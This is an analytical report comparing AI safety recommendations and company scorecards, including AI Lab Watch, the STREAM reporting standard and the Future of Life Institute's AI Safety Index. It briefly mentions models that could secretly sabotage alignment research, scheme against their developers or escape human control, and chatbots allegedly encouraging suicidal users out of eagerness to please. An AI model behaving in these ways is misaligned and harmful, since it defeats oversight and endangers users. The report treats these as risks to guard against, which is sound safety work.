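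| Very capable systems | Build the least capable AGI that can prevent a catastrophe by others | Discuss in advance what to do with them and when to stop | Have a plan for what happens after AGI, and publish its outline if that is safe |

All three want strong security and serious alignment research, but they disagree about speed. Karnofsky would generally like companies to show off less, Yudkowsky wants a good project to pull far ahead, and the first task on Bowman's list is to keep up. One argument for staying at the front is that a company with a lead has time to be careful and its researchers can study the most advanced models. But if every cautious company tries to get ahead for these reasons, they all go faster.

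One reader of Karnofsky's list concluded that the most helpful thing an AI company could do was to shut down its research. The reply was that this might slow only the relatively careful companies. That is a good argument against one company stopping alone, but not against an agreement among all of them, which the AI Futures Project puts first.

They also disagree about whether companies should try to get governments to pay more attention to AI. Karnofsky thought in 2023 that they generally should not, and left his reasons for a later piece. Stein-Perlman wants companies to inform policymakers, and the best plan he has heard depends on it. Under this plan, a company builds AI systems that can outperform top human scientists and that people can trust enough to follow their judgement. He assumes that building these systems and giving them enough time to work will take five to ten years after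 AGI, so the company persuades the US government to stop everyone from building vastly more powerful AI in the meantime.

Bowman's plan also relies on AI systems to do safety work, so people would need a way to know whether those systems were trustworthy. A 2025 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog judged it unlikely that researchers would understand alignment well enough in time, and even less likely that they would know if they had. A misaligned model could sabotage the research without anyone noticing. A comment under *The Checklist* on the Alignment Forum argues for putting much more effort into gaining time. The commenter would aim for more than three years between the arrival of AI systems that people can safely defer to and the point when competition forces a company to build a substantially superhuman one. More time would help only if researchers can use it to find a reliable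 test of trustworthiness, and neither plan guarantees that they will.

### What each author would pay

Yudkowsky hardly treats cost as a reason to do less, since no saving could justify weaker security if a leak would end the world. Military-grade protection would count as "excellent", but he doubted that a project could seek it without doing harm, because he did not trust the institutions that could provide it. Money matters to him mainly as a way to gain a lead, which the project can then use to be more cautious.

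He also does not let a strength make up for a weakness. He thought OpenAI's resources could make it a credible place for donors and researchers to gather, but only if it were adequate in the other five respects. With a weighted average, by contrast, a company with full marks in five equally weighted categories and zero in the sixth would score 83%, even if the sixth were security and anyone could steal its models.

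Karnofsky thinks an AI company needs commercial success, because one that cannot raise money, hire good people or build cutting-edge models will not stay relevant. He describes its leaders as walking "a sort of tightrope" between success and caution, but does not say how much success a company should sacrifice. He generally prefers its promises about dangerous models to be non-binding, because nobody can predict the future well enough to write binding ones. He also offers a useful test for decisions that a company presents as good for humanity, which is to ask whether a wish to make money would have led to the same decision. Training a chatbot to avoid toxic language, for example, also makes it easier to sell.

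Karnofsky adds that he could name more than one company that had made a serious effort at each suggestion, but he chose not to. If he was right, companies could do all of these things in some form. But readers cannot check the claim, and a serious effort can fall well short of what he asks.

Stein-Perlman makes the stronger claim that a responsible company should take the actions on his list alone, even if it loses some competitiveness, because they are important and demand little. He is unsure about two of them, preventing misuse and having outsiders check a company's risk assessments, and suspects that one company doing the second alone may achieve little. He also calls the post incomplete and says that a good version would set out the actions' drawbacks and which of these are worth accepting.

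In a footnote, Stein-Perlman suggests, as an example of a reasonable maximum for extreme security, $10 billion to set it up, $10 billion a year to run it, and a 75% slowdown in research. The slowdown could easily set a company back more than the spending. At a quarter of its normal speed, a company would take four years to do one year's research. A rival that started level and kept its normal speed would be three years' work ahead by then. For now, Stein-Perlman wants companies only to prepare, for instance by building data centres that they can make extremely secure later. He thought AI that made such protection necessary could plausibly appear as early as 2027.

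A reader's comment on *What AI companies should do* lists some downsides of openness. A government that learns more about a company's AI might merge several companies into a national programme to advance faster. Strong whistleblowing rules could lead to leaked secrets, and public discussion of risks could hurt the company's reputation. Outside inspectors might also disagree with the company about safety, though that possibility is the reason to have them.

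Bowman's first goal, keeping up with the best models, makes it hard to accept a safety measure so expensive that Anthropic would fall behind. The goal also suits his employer, which sells AI. That doesn't make it wrong, but Karnofsky's test for virtue that requires little sacrifice applies to it.

### A checklist that an outsider can grade

An outsider would struggle to grade a company on whether all its staff expect alignment to be extremely difficult. Yudkowsky described a related problem, which was that projects had no clear instructions for improving their understanding of alignment without relying on particular people. As of 2017, he thought success essentially depended on trusting him or his colleague Nate Soares, or possibly the researcher Paul Christiano. A company that disagrees about whom to trust cannot do much with that advice.

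*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for what companies should disclose about their dangerous-capability evaluations in model reports, which describe a new model and its safety tests. The first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method.

Luca Righetti of GovAI, one of the eight authors, had already written a checklist for analysing such reports. The three lead authors expanded it separately, then merged their drafts. They revised the result after comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people then used a near-final version to grade two recent model reports, and the authors clarified the wording after their feedback.

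The recommendations are also meant to avoid giving companies much more work than a rigorous evaluation already requires, or making them publish anything that could help someone build a weapon. A company can leave out sensitive details without losing marks if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and that body vouches for them in the report.

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. The groups cover the threat a test addresses, how the test works, how the testers got the best performance out of the model, how well the model scored, what they compared it with, and what they concluded. On each criterion, a report earns 1 point if it meets the minimum requirement and all or most of the further ones, 0.5 if it meets only the minimum, and 0 otherwise.

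For example, a company earns nothing on the statistical uncertainty criterion if it reports only that its model answered 47% of the questions correctly, because readers can't tell how much the score might vary by chance. It earns half a point if it adds a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 52%, and the full point if it also states clearly that the figures come from ten runs of the test. McCaslin and colleagues think a report that falls short of full credit on any applicable criterion doesn't give outsiders enough information to scrutinise the tests.

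Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three graders had helped to write STREAM. Usually two of them graded each test independently, and the whole group settled disagreements by discussion or, occasionally, by majority vote. They also sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams for comment. The three reports were among the most detailed of their time, and all came out before STREAM, so the companies had not been trying to meet it.

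Several of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, and the comparison counts 23. At least one report met each of 16 criteria at least partly, but none met any of the other seven. The best-reported test in the Claude report met 11 of 23 applicable criteria at least partly, and no test in the Gemini report met more than 5 of 19. In the o3 report, one test met 11 of 20 and another met 8 of 22. None of the companies gave an example question from any test or said exactly what results would have changed its conclusion about the model.

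Some missing details change what a reader would conclude. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model had to choose one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI stated which version it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report. Still, someone who read only that report could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at solving virology lab problems.

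The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, the model scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts had taken the harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favours the model. Readers learn much more about the danger from a comparison with experts than from one with earlier models.

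### What is gained and lost by being specific

A company can act on STREAM immediately because its staff know which sentence to add to which part of the report. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers, they found that many criteria took only a few sentences. An outsider can then check whether those sentences are there. Reed and colleagues still found some subjective judgement unavoidable, and expected reasonable people to dispute some of their grades. If three people who helped to write such detailed criteria can disagree about them, a broad demand for "good" evaluations will be harder to grade.

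STREAM measures only how well a company reports its tests, so a company can get a perfect score even if the test was poor, the decision was rushed and the model is dangerous. One criterion asks how long the relevant staff had to consider the results before release. A company that writes "one day" gets full credit, while one that allowed three months but didn't report it loses the point. STREAM defends this choice on the grounds that readers who see "one day" can object for themselves, and it warns against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

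STREAM also leaves out most of the concerns in the broad lists, including security, the legal duties of directors and what to do with an AI that can replace scientists. Even within biology, it excludes studies of whether people perform dangerous tasks better with a model's help, which can be closer to the real risk than a set of questions. STREAM anticipates revisions as the science of testing develops, whereas Yudkowsky's 2017 demand that foreign governments should not be able to steal the code has not needed any.

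Specific demands can still be large. A rule requiring the eight-week audit from the rewritten survey statement would be easy to check but very expensive to follow. STREAM was designed, in consultation with companies, to keep the burden low, but an equally precise standard could have been far more burdensome. Stein-Perlman's security proposal has a deadline of about three months and a suggested maximum price, and an outside auditor could test it with a drill if the company agreed. Most of his other demands, such as having a "good plan" for AGI, would need much more work before anyone could score them, and he had already attempted some of that work for AI Lab Watch.

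## How did AI Lab Watch turn recommendations into scores?

Scoring a recommendation such as "prepare for scheming" requires breaking it into items that an outsider can mark from public information, then deciding how much each item counts. Zach Stein-Perlman did this for AI Lab Watch in April 2024 and again in May 2025, after other people in the field had told him at length what was wrong with his first attempt.

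### One author, two versions

Stein-Perlman launched the site in beta and asked readers for better criteria, missing sources, technical help and an institution that might take the project in. He wrote that their response would help him decide whether to keep spending most of his time on it or largely drop it.

An early supporter thought the site could help address the common accusation that people who worry about catastrophic AI risk favour Anthropic because they have friends there. The supporter thought the accusation had some merit, since many of these people could not explain exactly how Anthropic differed from OpenAI.

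The first version's categories included deployment, risk assessment, training, security, internal governance and alignment research. Stein-Perlman gave credit in these categories for steps such as promising to assess risks before release, checking customers' identities, having a whistleblower policy, and employing someone to work on "scalable oversight", which means finding ways to supervise AI on tasks that people struggle to check.

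Over the following year, Stein-Perlman also wrote a blog about the companies. He examined whether Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission, had any real power, and he reviewed the safety frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI had rewritten. He also added unscored pages on companies' commitments, integrity and lobbying.

On 26 May 2025 Stein-Perlman, in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025), announced a replacement whose content he had redone from scratch. It has seven categories, with these weights:

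- **Risk assessment (27%).** Companies should test whether models have dangerous capabilities, and prepare to check whether models will behave well when the stakes are high.
- **Scheming risk prevention (21%).** If companies can't reliably prevent scheming, they should prepare to catch some of the models that do it and to use possibly scheming models safely, especially in internal deployment.
- **Boosting safety research (14%).** They should research extreme risks, publish the results, and give outside researchers mentoring and deep access to models.
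- **Misuse prevention (12%).** They should prepare to stop customers from using models to cause a catastrophe, once models are capable enough for that.
- **Preparation for extreme security (12%).** They should be able to protect their model weights and code from the most capable attackers by the time AI greatly speeds up research.
- **Risk information sharing (8%).** They should tell others about incidents, risks and capabilities, but keep some capabilities research to themselves.
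- **Planning (6%).** They should plan for the possibility that dangerous capabilities arrive soon and safety turns out to be hard.

Much of this matches the list of recommendations he had published in October 2024.

### How the totals add up

A copy of AI Lab Watch, up to date as of 13 July 2025, has these scores for seven companies (all figures are percentages):

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
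|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27 | 44 | 29 | 32 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Boosting safety research | 14 | 68 | 56 | 37 | 28 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Misuse prevention | 12 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk information sharing | 8 | 35 | 13 | 32 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
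| Planning | 6 | 14 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | 100 | 27 | 21 | 17 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Each total is a weighted average. Multiply a company's score in each category by the category's weight, then add up the results. For Anthropic:

0.27 × 44 + 0.21 × 3 + 0.14 × 68 + 0.12 × 12 + 0.12 × 3 + 0.08 × 35 + 0.06 × 14
= 11.88 + 0.63 + 9.52 + 1.44 + 0.36 + 2.80 + 0.84
= 27.47

For DeepMind:

0.27 × 29 + 0.21 × 8 + 0.14 × 56 + 0.12 × 4 + 0.12 × 5 + 0.08 × 13 + 0.06 × 26
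= 7.83 + 1.68 + 7.84 + 0.48 + 0.60 + 1.04 + 1.56
= 21.03

Anthropic got over three-quarters of its total from risk assessment and safety research. Scheming and extreme security together carry a third of the weight, but Anthropic got only one of the 33 points available for them. A high rank therefore mostly reflects testing models and publishing research. No company scored above 8% for scheming or 5% for extreme security, the two categories that cover preparations Stein-Perlman considers necessary for much more powerful AI.

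Someone who thinks the main danger is a model that deceives its developers might count only scheming and planning. If those two categories keep their relative weights, DeepMind scores (21 × 8 + 6 × 26) / 27 = 12, Anthropic scores (21 × 3 + 6 × 14) / 27 = 5.4, and OpenAI drops to 1.6. DeepMind's score is more than twice Anthropic's, though no judgement about either company has changed.

Only a drastic change in the weights produces this result, however. If all seven categories counted equally, Anthropic would have 26%, DeepMind 20% and OpenAI 15%, which is the same order as before. If planning's weight grew and the other six shrank in proportion, planning would have to go from 6% to about 39% of the total before DeepMind caught up with Anthropic. A reader who broadly shares Stein-Perlman's priorities can change his weights slightly and still get the same top three in the same order.

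The order lower down depends much more on the category weights. Meta and xAI each scored 1% for risk assessment, 2% for scheming, 28% in one other category and zero in the rest. Meta's total is 5% and xAI's is 3% only because Meta got its 28% for safety research, which has a weight of 14%, while xAI got its 28% for sharing information, which has a weight of 8%.

The weights are hard to dispute because each one combines Stein-Perlman's judgements of how important something currently is for safety and how much the criteria reveal about it. Planning may have just 6% because he thinks plans matter little at present, or because outsiders can learn little about them. His recommendations strongly emphasise having a plan, which makes the second explanation more likely. A reader who disagrees about importance would need to know how much of the 6% comes from each judgement, but the scorecard gives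 only the combined number. In 2024 a reader asked for a way to try different weights, and Stein-Perlman posted a spreadsheet of the first version's scores. It lets people change the weights but doesn't separate the two judgements.

### "I endorse the words more than the numbers"

Stein-Perlman wrote on the site, "I endorse the words more than the numbers", and described the weights and the scores on particular criteria as largely judgement calls. When he announced the 2025 version, he said he didn't feel great about the numbers and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information.

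Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why, in that case, the website had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing, that they conveyed a lot of real information, and that he knew no good way to make them less prominent without losing their value. Oliver Habryka, who did some of the design, said that without the numbers readers would face a huge amount of prose, whereas the table can help them find where companies differ most or do especially badly. Another reader thought it silly to put percentages on guesswork and asked what a score of 37%, or 100%, would mean.

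Habryka's defence is convincing for the individual cells, because someone who sees 35% for Anthropic and 13% for DeepMind under information sharing can click on both and read why. It is less convincing for the totals, which don't help anyone find a particular piece of evidence and are the numbers people are most likely to repeat without the explanation. A version without the totals would have kept most of what Habryka and Stein-Perlman valued.

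### What critics said about the first version

The most detailed criticism in 2024 came from a commenter at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that co-sponsored California's AI safety bill SB 1047. Stein-Perlman called this kind of feedback very helpful. He said he had some factual disagreements but didn't list them in his reply. He engaged more fully with other readers' objections, and some of the criticism influenced the 2025 version.

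The commenter's main complaint was that the site claimed to cover "extreme risks" but dealt mostly with rogue AI (AI that escapes human control) and much less with biological weapons. He thought the site should say at the outset that its author saw loss of control as the main extreme risk. He also said that if he were tracking rogue AI, he would look closely at what companies plan to do once AI can automate AI research.

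The 2025 version partly meets this objection. It has separate categories for scheming and misuse, so readers can see how much of the total depends on scheming. Stein-Perlman also introduces himself on the site as someone worried about future AI causing an existential catastrophe. (Another reader had complained that the site gave no information about him.) The security category now refers to the time when AI greatly speeds up research. But scheming still has almost twice the weight of misuse, and Stein-Perlman still describes the project as tracking what companies do "in terms of safety", which many people would take to include more than catastrophes.

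The same commenter objected that some criteria overlapped. A company could get credit for work on scalable oversight under training and for closely related work under two alignment categories, which he called triple counting. He also questioned what counted as alignment research, because Stein-Perlman had given Meta little credit for dozens of papers that it described as alignment work. In 2025 a single category covered safety research, which removed the most obvious overlap. Meta scored 28% in it, well behind the top three but ahead of Microsoft, DeepSeek and xAI. Research still had to concern extreme risks to count, so the dispute about which papers qualify remained.

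#### Credit for promises

The commenter found it odd that companies got so many points for voluntary commitments, which they can easily break. But he was also surprised that Microsoft had only 1% for risk assessment, because it had signed voluntary commitments at the White House to check for the relevant dangers. These complaints are consistent only if signing is good evidence that a company does the checks. Stein-Perlman evidently didn't think it was in Microsoft's case, and Microsoft still had 1% in 2025.

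Readers of Stein-Perlman's launch post on the Effective Altruism Forum discussed the value of OpenAI's promise of computing power for its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. One person reported that OpenAI employees outside the team complained that it had too much computing power, and that people on the team saw the computing power as a real asset. OpenAI disbanded the team soon after the launch, and a reader asked whether the company's score for its alignment programme should drop to zero.

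Giving credit only for action causes a different problem for companies such as Meta, which lets anyone download the weights of many of its models. The commenter from the Center for AI Safety said that the deployment category seemed to penalise companies for this kind of open release, although it was not clearly bad at the time. Another reader, who had given feedback before the launch, agreed that something was wrong. The criteria required specific safeguards, such as checking who customers are, that no company can enforce once people have downloaded a model, and they applied even to models too weak to be dangerous. This reader thought that releasing a model like Meta's Llama 3 70B was probably good if it was part of a sound overall policy, and suggested giving full marks to any company with a credible plan to add safeguards when its models became powerful.

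Stein-Perlman agreed that he should reword the criterion so that a company could either check its customers' identities or show that it was ready to do so at a reasonable danger level. He hadn't put much effort into this because he didn't think it would change any company's score. But the new wording brings back the problem of promises, since a company could earn the points by announcing a plan. One participant in the discussion was particularly unwilling to accept plans for security, and couldn't think of any demonstration that would be fully convincing. A computer system that had withstood well-equipped professional attackers would be reasonable evidence for part of a company's security.

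In much of the 2025 version, Stein-Perlman judged companies on their preparation. The misuse category covers the safeguards that models offered through companies' own servers will need "once models are capable of enabling catastrophic harm". This removes most of the penalty for releasing a harmless model openly. It also means he had to judge whether a company was truly preparing or only saying so. He seems to have judged this strictly, since OpenAI got 0% for planning and 0% for extreme security despite having a published safety framework.

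#### Security and governance

The commenter thought the first version's security scores looked "backward". Large technology companies have spent years protecting data centres for their customers, and he doubted that start-ups such as Anthropic and OpenAI could already be better at it. In 2025 Stein-Perlman instead scored companies on whether they were preparing to withstand top-priority operations by the world's most capable attackers. Google DeepMind scored 5%, Anthropic scored 3%, and every other company, including Microsoft, scored 0%. These scores could all be right even if Microsoft protects its models from ordinary criminals much better than Anthropic does, so they don't settle the original dispute.

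The commenter estimated that whistleblower policies made up 30% of the internal governance category and not using non-disparagement agreements (contracts that forbid former staff to criticise the company) 20%. Companies got no points for having a chief risk officer or an internal audit committee, though most of GovAI's respondents had favoured both. He argued that big, old companies have many procedures that stop one leader from acting alone, and that the scores seemed to depend too much on a company's legal form.

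The 2025 version has no governance category, so this criticism led to less coverage instead of better criteria. The omission may be justified, because outsiders can easily find out whether a company has a chief risk officer but not whether anyone listens to that person, so checking for one would reveal little. Even so, the scorecard no longer has a heading for companies' decision-making, which was one of Stein-Perlman's main subjects in 2024.

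The commenter also wanted points for how companies respond to legislation, because some had opposed SB 1047 far more fiercely than others. Stein-Perlman discussed lobbying on a separate page, and none of the seven categories covers it. He was more receptive to a reader who suggested a row for transparency. He asked what a company could publish to show that its safety culture was adequate, and said that criteria should ideally be objective. The information-sharing category covers part of that suggestion.

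### Do the companies' test reports support their claims?

Risk assessment carries the most weight in the scorecard and is judged mainly on companies' own reports on their dangerous-capability evaluations. In *I made a new safety scorecard* (May 2025), Stein-Perlman announced the new scorecard and a second website about these reports, AI Safety Claims Analysis. As far as he knew, almost nobody else was analysing the reports.

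He read each company's latest report, found the claim that a model was not too dangerous, and checked whether the published results supported it. He looked for an explanation of why the results implied safety, including what result would have changed the company's mind. He also looked for a serious effort at *elicitation*, which means getting the best performance out of a model, for example by giving it suitable tools. A model that does badly in testing because it lacks a tool, such as a calculator, may still be dangerous when a user provides one.

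The report on OpenAI's o3 shows how he applied the first test. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, and so had not yet reached its "High" level. It published results from four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 did so well on one that OpenAI said the test was close to its limit, and it matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. He concluded in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) that these results seem to suggest that o3 had dangerous capabilities, and certainly don't rule them out.

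OpenAI could still have been right, because someone who answers written questions well may be unable to talk a beginner through months of laboratory work. But if that was OpenAI's reason, even a perfect score on the four tests would not have shown danger, and OpenAI needed other evidence of safety, such as an experiment in which novices try the work with and without the model. If high scores do indicate danger, OpenAI needed to say how high they must be. It provided neither the other evidence nor a threshold score, so readers could not tell what o3 would have had to do to reach the "High" level.

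Stein-Perlman found similar gaps elsewhere. Google DeepMind said Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't consistently get people through the key stages of making a weapon, but published only six multiple-choice results. Anthropic said Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold of concern for biological weapons, but mostly didn't explain what its thresholds meant or which tests the decision depended on.

#### How much elicitation can matter

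Stein-Perlman's clearest example of poor elicitation is Meta's. Meta tested its models on a set of cybersecurity tasks, got low scores, and concluded that such models were currently unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defence. Other researchers repeated the tests but let the model reason step by step and use tools, and the score on one test rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman says Meta's conclusion was correct, because the model did not have dangerous cyber capabilities, but that its tests gave no good reason to believe it. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* (2025) adds that Meta later acknowledged the lack of tools and step-by-step reasoning as a limitation, then used the same method again.

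A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. If a model solves a task 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model managed it once in ten tries, reasoning that developers could probably improve such a model easily. It later gave models one attempt on its tests of AI research. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of this kind, then recalculated to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

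Stein-Perlman prefers to give a model several attempts at a task, because real users can try again and keep the best result. This is a good argument when the user can tell which result is best, as with a program that either runs or crashes. It is weaker when the user might not recognise the right answer, as with a novice following instructions for a dangerous experiment.

He also compared Anthropic's results with METR's on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic scored Claude 3.6 Sonnet at 0.21, while METR had scored the same model at 0.51. Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newer model it was assessing, at 0.24. The gap between the two testers' scores for the same model was therefore ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because of differences in its internal systems. Stein-Perlman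 presumed that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but said there might be a fine reason for this and that Anthropic should explain.

#### How strong is the finding?

Stein-Perlman found that the reports mostly didn't support the companies' claims. The evidence is better for the missing explanations than for the poor elicitation. Readers can check the reports for the missing explanations themselves, and Reed and colleagues later found the same gap. The elicitation examples prove that testers can badly underestimate a model, but not how often this happens. Stein-Perlman calls these examples "cherry-picked" and says that companies publish too little for a systematic analysis.

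One commenter found the argument a bit circular and asked who decides what a good evaluation is. The question is fair for elicitation, since testers can always try harder and somebody has to decide when they have done enough. It is a weaker objection to the request for an explanation, because a company can choose its own threshold and readers only need to know what it is.

Another reader defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that current tests don't require a model to remember things over long periods or keep learning, so a model can do very well on them and still be of limited use in practice. A company therefore shouldn't raise the alarm just because a model beats experts on a test. The reader still thought Anthropic should have explained its reasoning.

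When someone else asked what followed from all this, Stein-Perlman said he didn't know. He didn't expect test results to much affect companies' safeguards or release decisions, because he thought their safety frameworks were weak or at least vague. He said he was making the site because companies tested their models poorly and misled people about it, and some experts knew this but nobody had written it up.

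*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025) reports that by August Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had started saying that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. Their case for safety now depended on filters that block dangerous answers and on security that keeps extremists from stealing the weights, rather than on the models lacking such capabilities. AI Lab Watch had categories for both subjects, and in July none of the four companies had scored above 12% in either. However, the security category concerned attackers far more capable than an extremist group, so those low scores don't show that the new claims were false.

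### Why the updates stopped

That post, dated 27 August 2025, is the last one about AI companies listed on Stein-Perlman's Effective Altruism Forum profile. His next post there, in October, was about how political donations can affect a person's career. He seems to have stopped maintaining the scorecard around September. By March 2026 he described himself as researching donation opportunities, and by September 2026 his profile mentioned research on priorities for philanthropy. Both profiles list AI Lab Watch as past work without explaining the change. His doubts about whether test results influence companies may have contributed, but he expressed them in June, when he was still working on both sites. The project had no staff or institution to take over from him, and the July 2025 scores don't cover anything the seven companies have done since.

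## How do the AI Safety Index and SaferAI grade companies?

For the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute's staff collect evidence and outside experts grade it, whereas AI Lab Watch depended largely on one person's spare time. A new edition of the Index comes out about twice a year. The fourth and latest, the Summer 2026 edition, appeared in July. SaferAI's own researchers grade only companies' safety frameworks, but they explain every score in writing.

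### From evidence to grade

The institute chose the nine companies based on how capable their models were on Arena, a website that ranks AI models, and whether they were still investing in new ones. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral, the only European company, was not in the previous edition. DeepSeek had no top-ten model when the institute chose the companies in April, but the institute kept it for one more edition because DeepSeek was still investing in very advanced AI.

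Staff then gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. The risk assessment domain has six indicators, including whether outside experts test a model before release. Information sharing has ten, including whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect anything companies did after that date.

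The public evidence includes companies' reports on their models, benchmark results and news stories. To fill some of the gaps, the institute emailed the companies a survey in April with 35 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

The entry on serious incidents shows what the survey can add. Between February 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI published nine reports on how it had stopped people from misusing its models. In its survey response, it disclosed that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body about serious incidents. The reviewers had to decide how much each fact mattered.

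For the Chinese companies, staff added summaries of Chinese law. A company in China may make few voluntary promises but still have to assess its models' security and report illegal content to the authorities. The summaries help reviewers interpret the lack of promises, though it is debatable whether obeying the law deserves credit. These companies evidently received some credit for it, since the institute comments that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than their own initiative on safety.

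Seven reviewers received the evidence on 3 June. Five are professors who study AI, including Stuart Russell. The other two are Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. Russell and Trager also answered GovAI's 2023 survey. The institute says it chose the reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest.

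Reviewers graded the domains they knew about, giving each company one letter per domain instead of marking every indicator. The standards are absolute, so all nine companies could get an A or all nine could fail. In the governance domain, an A requires clear, enforceable accountability at all levels. A C means a company has basic mechanisms but applies them inconsistently or describes them unclearly, and an F means it has no credible system.

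The institute sets no weights for the indicators within a domain, so each reviewer decides how much each indicator counts. The institute averages the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, then averages the six domain scores equally to get the total.

This freedom is useful because it lets reviewers give serious incidents more weight. Four of the nine indicators of current harm are benchmark results, and only one is a company's record of such incidents. If all nine counted equally, a disastrous record could lose a company at most a ninth of the marks. The reviewers gave xAI an F in this domain and criticised it over reports that people had used its Grok model to generate child sexual abuse material on a large scale.

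But nobody outside the panel can tell how much those reports counted. The institute also keeps individual grades confidential, which hides how far the reviewers disagreed. A domain average of 2.0 could mean that everyone gave a C, or that half gave an A and half an F.

### The Summer 2026 grades

The institute converts letter grades to numbers as many American universities do. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. The "Score" column below shows the institute's published totals, and the last column shows the plain average of each company's six grades.

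| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall | Score | Average of letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | C+ | 2.66 | 2.55 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | C | 2.28 | 2.10 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | C | 2.01 | 1.95 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | D+ | 1.32 | 1.05 |
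| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | D- | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | D- | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | F | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | F | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | F | 0.33 | 0.12 |

Companies did best on information sharing and worst on existential safety, which covers their preparations for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Six of the nine failed existential safety, and none got more than a D+. Reviewers found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no explicit strategy for such AI, and one called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". These three companies scored higher than the rest because they had published more relevant research and done more to support outside researchers.

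Some of these judgements depend on disputed scientific questions. One reviewer argued that interpretability (examining a model's internal workings) is inadequate as a company's main safety strategy because detecting a problem doesn't prevent it. A researcher who expects interpretability to expose a scheming model in time would probably grade the same evidence more generously. A reviewer also objected to relying mainly on alignment. In some of the worst harms so far, such as chatbots allegedly encouraging suicidal users, the model was arguably too eager to please. Absolute standards can't settle these disagreements, because someone still has to judge which precautions would work.

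Seven of the eight companies that were also in the winter edition scored lower this time. DeepSeek and xAI each lost more than half a point, while Meta rose from 1.10 to 1.32. Small changes in score mean little, because the panel had a new member and the institute added two indicators on current harms.

Anthropic's overall score fell only from 2.67 to 2.66, but all six of its letter grades changed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave it a B for risk assessment and an A- for information sharing, and both grades have since fallen. The other four each rose by one step, including the grade for its safety framework, which went from a C+ to a B- even though reviewers criticised the company for weakening its promise to pause.

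### Why the letters don't average to the score

Anthropic's six letter grades are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3. Their average is 2.55, but the institute published a score of 2.66.

The gap probably arises because the institute calculates the total from the exact domain scores and rounds them only to display them as letters. Suppose three reviewers gave a company's safety framework a B+, a B and a C+. Their average is (3.3 + 3.0 + 2.3) / 3 = 2.87. If a B requires at least 3.0, the table will show a B-. A reader who converts that B- back into a number gets 2.7, which is 0.17 too low. In Anthropic's case, an average loss of 0.11 per domain would account for the whole gap.

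This explanation assumes that the institute always rounds down. The institute doesn't say so, but it calls the numbers "grade boundaries", and all nine published totals are higher than the letters imply. Rounding to the nearest letter would raise some scores and lower others.

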